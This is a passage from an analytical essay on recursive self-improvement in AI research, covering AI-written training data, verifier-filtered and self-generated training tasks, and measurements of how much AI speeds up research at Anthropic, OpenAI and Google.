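The practical risk depends on how much AI-written code training sets contain, and outsiders have little information about that. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, but doesn't say how much was used. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's published summary for that model, finds that the summary mostly describes the training data at a high level. California's AB 2013 requires companies to disclose the sources of their datasets and the number and types of data points. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues that Anthropic and its competitors aren't taking the law seriously.

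Even a developer that wanted to publish the full AI-written share of its training data would have difficulty measuring it. It can count the data it generated itself, but not the unmarked AI-written code it collects from public repositories. The share of public commits with an AI marker, roughly 5% in March 2026, isn't a good substitute because training sets also include many years of older code, and developers may remove duplicates, discard weak code or train on their best sources several times.

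### Training on work that has passed a check

Developers also produce training data deliberately. Agents attempt a task many times, a test or proof checker identifies the successful attempts, and developers add those to the training data. The model wrote all the attempts, but the check adds information the model didn't have about which ones were correct.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with an image model trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on its own images, with a verifier removing the bad ones, the model produced digits that looked comparable to those of a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, the digits degraded badly. The researchers' theory predicts that such gains level off, and may reverse, unless the verifier is perfect, because the model gradually comes to match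 the information built into the verifier. When tests serve as the verifier for code, for example, and none of them includes week-number dates, selecting programs that pass won't teach a model to handle those dates.

Filtering doesn't have to reduce variety. *Formal Disco* (2026) describes a system that generates programs along with proofs that they meet their specifications. Over successive rounds, the programs became more varied in features such as loop structure and lemma size. The system was designed to increase variety in those features, so other features may have become more uniform.

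### Training tasks made by AI

An agent that learns by trial and error needs tasks of the right difficulty, and AI systems now make many of these too. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), one model both plants bugs in real software projects and learns to repair them. To plant a bug, the model damages working code and removes the tests that would reveal the damage. Automatic checks confirm the bug is real. The model then has to repair the code, using the removed tests as its description of what the code should do.

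If the model repairs a bug in some attempts but not all, the reward for planting that bug is 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of repair attempts that succeed. A bug that the model repairs once in eight attempts earns 0.775, and one that it repairs half the time earns 0.1. A bug that it always or never repairs earns −0.8. The model therefore learns to produce bugs that are hard but possible to fix.

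Training the model on bugs it had planted itself added 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-bench Pro, more than training on issues and tests that people had written or selected. Continuing to create new bugs also worked better than practising only on bugs from earlier rounds, which suggests that it helps to change the tasks as the model changes. However, the method still depends on existing software projects. Also, when Wei and colleagues gave the model only a basic instruction to plant bugs, it ended up making trivial one-line changes.

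Tasks that a model makes for itself can also be wasteful. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each of 63 such tasks four times. It failed every attempt on 47 tasks and passed every attempt on 3. In their training method, a model learns by comparing its better attempts with its worse ones, so it learned nothing from these 50 tasks (79%). A stronger model could solve some of the failed tasks, and the weaker model could learn from those solutions.

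Laboratories use AI-made tasks to train their own models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that an agent built 1,827 training environments, each with its own tools, tasks and programs to check the solutions. Another agent turned GitHub issues and pull requests into working test environments, so a later model practiced on public code, some of it perhaps written by AI. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a process in which one agent builds a coding task and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several other agents attempt the task, and a separate agent looks for errors and ways to cheat.

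Checking AI-made problems before training on them seems worthwhile. In *FrontierSmith* (2026), models trained on 200 AI-made problems scored 10.62 on a benchmark of open-ended programming problems if the training problems had been through two filters, and 8.57 if they hadn't. Models trained on existing contest problems with definite answers scored 5.38.

### Multi-Agent Self-Supervision

Tests can't judge some kinds of work, such as research reports. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used a model's own judgement instead. Its method, MASS, alternates between improving a written workflow and training the model on records of that workflow in use.

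The workflow specifies how a lead agent should divide a research task among sub-agents, in what order to call them, and what each should report back. The model carries out the task, compares the result with its best earlier one, and revises the workflow. It then runs the best workflow 18 times for each task and ranks the results. The researchers train the model on records of the top 15, with the workflow removed so that the model learns to organise the work without being told how. The improved model then starts the next cycle as worker, judge and workflow designer.

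Lee and colleagues ran two cycles with Qwen3.6-27B. On four research benchmarks, the final model's score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original's. The scores themselves changed less evenly:

| Benchmark | Original model | After 1 cycle | After 2 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (research) | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| DSBench (research) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| AstaBench (research) | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
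| MLR-Bench (research) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (coding) | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

The DSBench score rose by only 2%, so nearly all the improvement per token came from shorter output. On MLR-Bench, where a missing paper scores zero, the model finished 50 of 60 papers instead of 31, but the average score of finished papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88. AstaBench shows the same pattern. The model mainly got better at finishing its work, with no sign that the finished research improved. Both coding scores fell slightly.

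Much of the change was that the model began to do unprompted what the original could already do when asked. The original delegated work to sub-agents in 1 of 110 runs, and the final model did so in 87. When Lee and colleagues told both the original and the first-cycle model to organise a team, the first-cycle model won only 53.5% of comparisons. Training had made a stored procedure part of the model's default behaviour, so nobody had to supply it each time.

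### Whether two cycles can show compounding

Two cycles are too few to show that gains compound, because they allow only one comparison, between the first gain and the second. Even if the true improvement were the same in every cycle, the second gain would look larger about half the time by chance.

On three research tasks that Lee and colleagues kept out of training, outside judges preferred the first-cycle model to the original 53.9% of the time, and the second-cycle model to the first-cycle one 60.8% of the time. This is weak evidence that improvement sped up, because the first figure comes from 30 pairs of outputs and has a standard error of up to 9 points, more than the difference between the two figures. The model's skill as a judge improved more in the first cycle, when its agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91%, than in the second, when it rose to 93%.

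There is better evidence that the improver itself improved. Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out workflows from both the original and the first-cycle model, and the first-cycle model's workflows won 64% of the comparisons. Researchers would need more cycles, repeated runs and a comparison with a fixed improver to find out whether a better improver leads to larger gains.

The three rounds of training that Liang and colleagues ran don't show acceleration either. With help from the stronger model, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 28.5%, then 30.2%, then 31.7%. With self-made tasks alone, it rose to 28.2%, 28.6% and 29.1%, about half a point per round.

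## How much AI has sped up research inside AI companies

AI companies run a far larger version of these training loops in their daily work. At a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, agents write code for preparing data, training models and testing the results. Later agents read and run that code, and the company uses it to build the next model, which then works in the same codebase. A better training script can therefore help the agents that use it and improve the models that replace them, while a script in a public repository may never reach anyone who trains models.

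If reusable tools speed up AI progress anywhere, they should do so inside AI companies. These companies can also look up who wrote each line of code, how long tasks took and how good each new model was, but outsiders learn only what the companies choose to share.

### What Anthropic's code counts measure

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it.

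Neither figure measures the speed of research. The 80% is the share of code that Claude wrote, and it could reach 100% without any extra work getting done if Claude only wrote what engineers would otherwise have written. The eightfold increase measures output in lines of code, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Agents that rewrote existing functions instead of reusing them, as some did in RepoReuse, would increase the number of lines a company merged.

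Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut the rate of one class of errors to a thousandth of what it had been. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes did not save it four years of research time.

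More code also gives people more to review, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. The company now has Claude read every proposed change before it is merged. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

### OpenAI's figures on agent use

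OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reports how much the company's researchers use AI agents. It counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

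These measure how much work people hand to agents. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress, and active experimenters ran more per person in August than in any month since OpenAI started counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly over that period, and the company doesn't estimate how many of the extra experiments were due to agents.

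Researchers also ask one another for help less often. Posts have declined in one of the main channels for technical support, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because attendance had fallen. Asking an agent instead probably saves a good deal of time, but it could also weaken reuse a little, because other researchers may not be able to find an answer from someone's private session as they could in a shared channel.

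Agents still needed a lot of steering. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A follow-up by OpenAI in November found that agents' abilities were very uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a trained model).

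### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews with employees. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment.

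METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Current pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
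| Estimate that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

By the main estimate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two years at the earlier pace. The figure is lower when all developers are included, and METR suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

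The result depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. That interpretation is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR calls the 80% estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the speedup in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

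Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to check the 80% figure.

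METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic had its own interest in the result because it was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

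The assessment also gives an example of how much a company's wording can hide. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic privately reported a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely too high than too low. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of progress as a warning threshold. In a separate review of Anthropic's risk report, METR concluded that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed that threshold.

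The pace of progress doubled between the two periods METR compared, but two rates aren't enough to tell whether it is still rising or will keep rising. The benchmarks are also nearly saturated, and METR is unsure how closely scores on well-specified tasks track real-world usefulness.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

A company's progress depends on more than its researchers, so they would have to work much more than twice as fast to double it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, estimates how much faster they would have to be.

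Models improve because companies train them with more compute and because better methods get more out of the same compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double overall progress, since the average of 1 and 3 is 2. If methods used to contribute two-thirds of the progress, they have to arrive 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and how much of it is due to AI, and settles on a range of 2 to 3.

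Finding better methods also takes labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress in methods depends on the square root of each. With no extra compute for experiments, labour then has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find.

The same arithmetic can be run the other way, starting from estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers. The last column leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find, so it is slightly optimistic:

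| Estimate of how much faster researchers work | Speedup of labour | Implied speedup of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess, spring 2026 | 1.55 times | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| Median answer from 130 Anthropic employees, March 2026 | 4 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff, November 2026 | 12 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

The first two rows cover almost the same period but differ greatly. Anthropic expects that the true figure in March was somewhat below 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives 1.55 as a low-confidence guess and says that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, so the agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 only mildly supports either figure.

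If Redwood's guess was about right, AI can't have caused most of the speedup in early 2026. Other evidence from that period supports this. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain Mythos Preview. Anthropic at first attributed the jump to advances by human researchers, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's model documentation. METR's 80% refers to the pace in autumn, so it is compatible with the early 2026 evidence only if AI's contribution grew very quickly during the year.

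### AI-made parts in the process that builds models

Company-wide averages don't reveal whether anything an AI system made was used again. Individual cases do, and the best documented are from Google. AlphaEvolve, which also set some of the mathematical records that EinsteinArena's agents later beat, has Gemini models propose changes to a program and keeps the changes that score well on automatic tests. In 2025, Google DeepMind described several of its results that had gone into Google's own systems:

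| What AlphaEvolve made | What uses it | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| A faster way to divide up matrix multiplication | The software that trains Gemini | 23% faster for that operation, 1% off total training time |
| A rule for assigning jobs to computers | Google's data centres | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, on average |
| A simpler arithmetic circuit | The design of a later Google AI chip | Little or none, because ordinary design software found the same simplification |

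The matrix multiplication result is an example of recursive self-improvement, because Gemini models helped write code that was then used to train later Gemini models. The gain was small. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI software grows 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a 1% saving is worth about four days of ordinary progress. The 23% speedup in the operation reduced total training time by only 1% because the operation took only about a twentieth of that time, an example of Amdahl's law. But every later training run that uses the code gets the same time saving without further work.

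The cases from 2026 are more varied, but companies have published fewer useful numbers about them. DeepSeek's models train in environments that agents built, but DeepSeek hasn't reported how much human work this saved. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. The diagnosis helped many jobs, but it saved a few days only once, whereas AlphaEvolve's code saves a little every time it runs.

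In another Anthropic project, AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They worked in parallel, designing their own experiments and sharing results. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But their method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models, so it did not directly give the company a better way to build Claude.

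### Better models, more compute or accumulated tools

Research at these companies could have sped up through reuse, with agents drawing on a growing stock of tools and findings, but it could also have sped up because the models got better or the companies had more compute.

Anthropic tests how much models can speed up a small training program. The average speedup rose from 2.9 to 52 times within a year, which is good evidence that models got better. Each model's faster code has to pass the same correctness checks. As Anthropic describes the test, a new model isn't given earlier models' faster versions to build on, so the rise comes from greater ability rather than reusing earlier code. Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a speedup of real training, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was.

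Spending on agents at OpenAI may also have risen because the models improved. The median researcher's spending was roughly level from June into July, then about quadrupled by late August. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that researchers had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A library of tools would be unlikely to become four times as useful within weeks.

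METR ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as an explanation for the speedup, but compute could still contribute in other ways, because companies also need it to run experiments and the agents themselves. If OpenAI's researchers get more done because each uses $600 of compute a day, part of the apparent gain from AI comes from spending more on compute.

None of these sources measures the effect of accumulated tools separately. METR's 80% and the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI all combine the effect of the latest models' abilities with the effect of whatever earlier models left in the codebase. A larger codebase could even be slowing agents down, but the figures wouldn't show it if the gains from better models were larger.

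A company could measure fairly easily how much its newer tools speed up research, because version control keeps the old code. It could give a current model the same research tasks twice, once with today's internal tools, skills and notes and once with those from a year ago. If the tasks took 10 days with the old tools and 8 with the new ones, the new tools would make the work 1.25 times as fast. Repeating the test with last year's model would show whether older models need the tools more, as the smaller models did in Guo and colleagues' household tasks. The company would also have to separate tools written by agents from tools written by people. Weco ran a similar but far smaller test of harnesses when it compared AIDE²'s agents at different stages.

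### Whether people are part of the "self"

People choose the goals, approve the spending and judge the results in all these cases. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. An automated loop needs a signal to replace human judgement, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. Tests provide a good signal for code, which is why models have improved so much at it. Salvaggio argues that skill at tasks with checkable answers doesn't imply skill at the rest of research, and that a closed loop without fresh input would turn into something like the feedback from a microphone too close to its speaker.

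Salvaggio describes a study in which agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a 2026 AI conference. The agents had to design and run experiments and draw conclusions, and human researchers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they were bad at deciding what evidence would settle a question and at abandoning an approach that had clearly failed. On this view, the company improves as a combination of people and models, and the people can't yet be removed.

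Anthropic argues that Claude's lack of good research judgement may not matter much for the speed of research. Even if Claude never acquires it, people can spend most of their time setting directions, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work, and leave the rest to Claude. Each researcher then directs far more work than before. Anthropic also thinks models may eventually learn research judgement, as they have learned other abilities they once lacked.

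The first part of this reply is convincing about speed, but not about the "compounding acceleration" that Anthropic infers from it. If people still do 5% of the work and do it no faster, Amdahl's law limits research to 20 times its old speed. To exceed that limit, AI would also have to choose research directions or help people choose them faster.

The evidence that AI is starting to direct research is weaker than it first looks. Mythos Preview's suggestions beat the researcher's next step 64% of the time, but Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher's next step was a good one, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still a minimal part of what agents write.

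Salvaggio's point counts against the idea that AI already improves itself without people, which neither company claims. It doesn't rule out recursive improvement, because people can be part of a system that gets better at improving itself, as they always were in Engelbart's bootstrapping.
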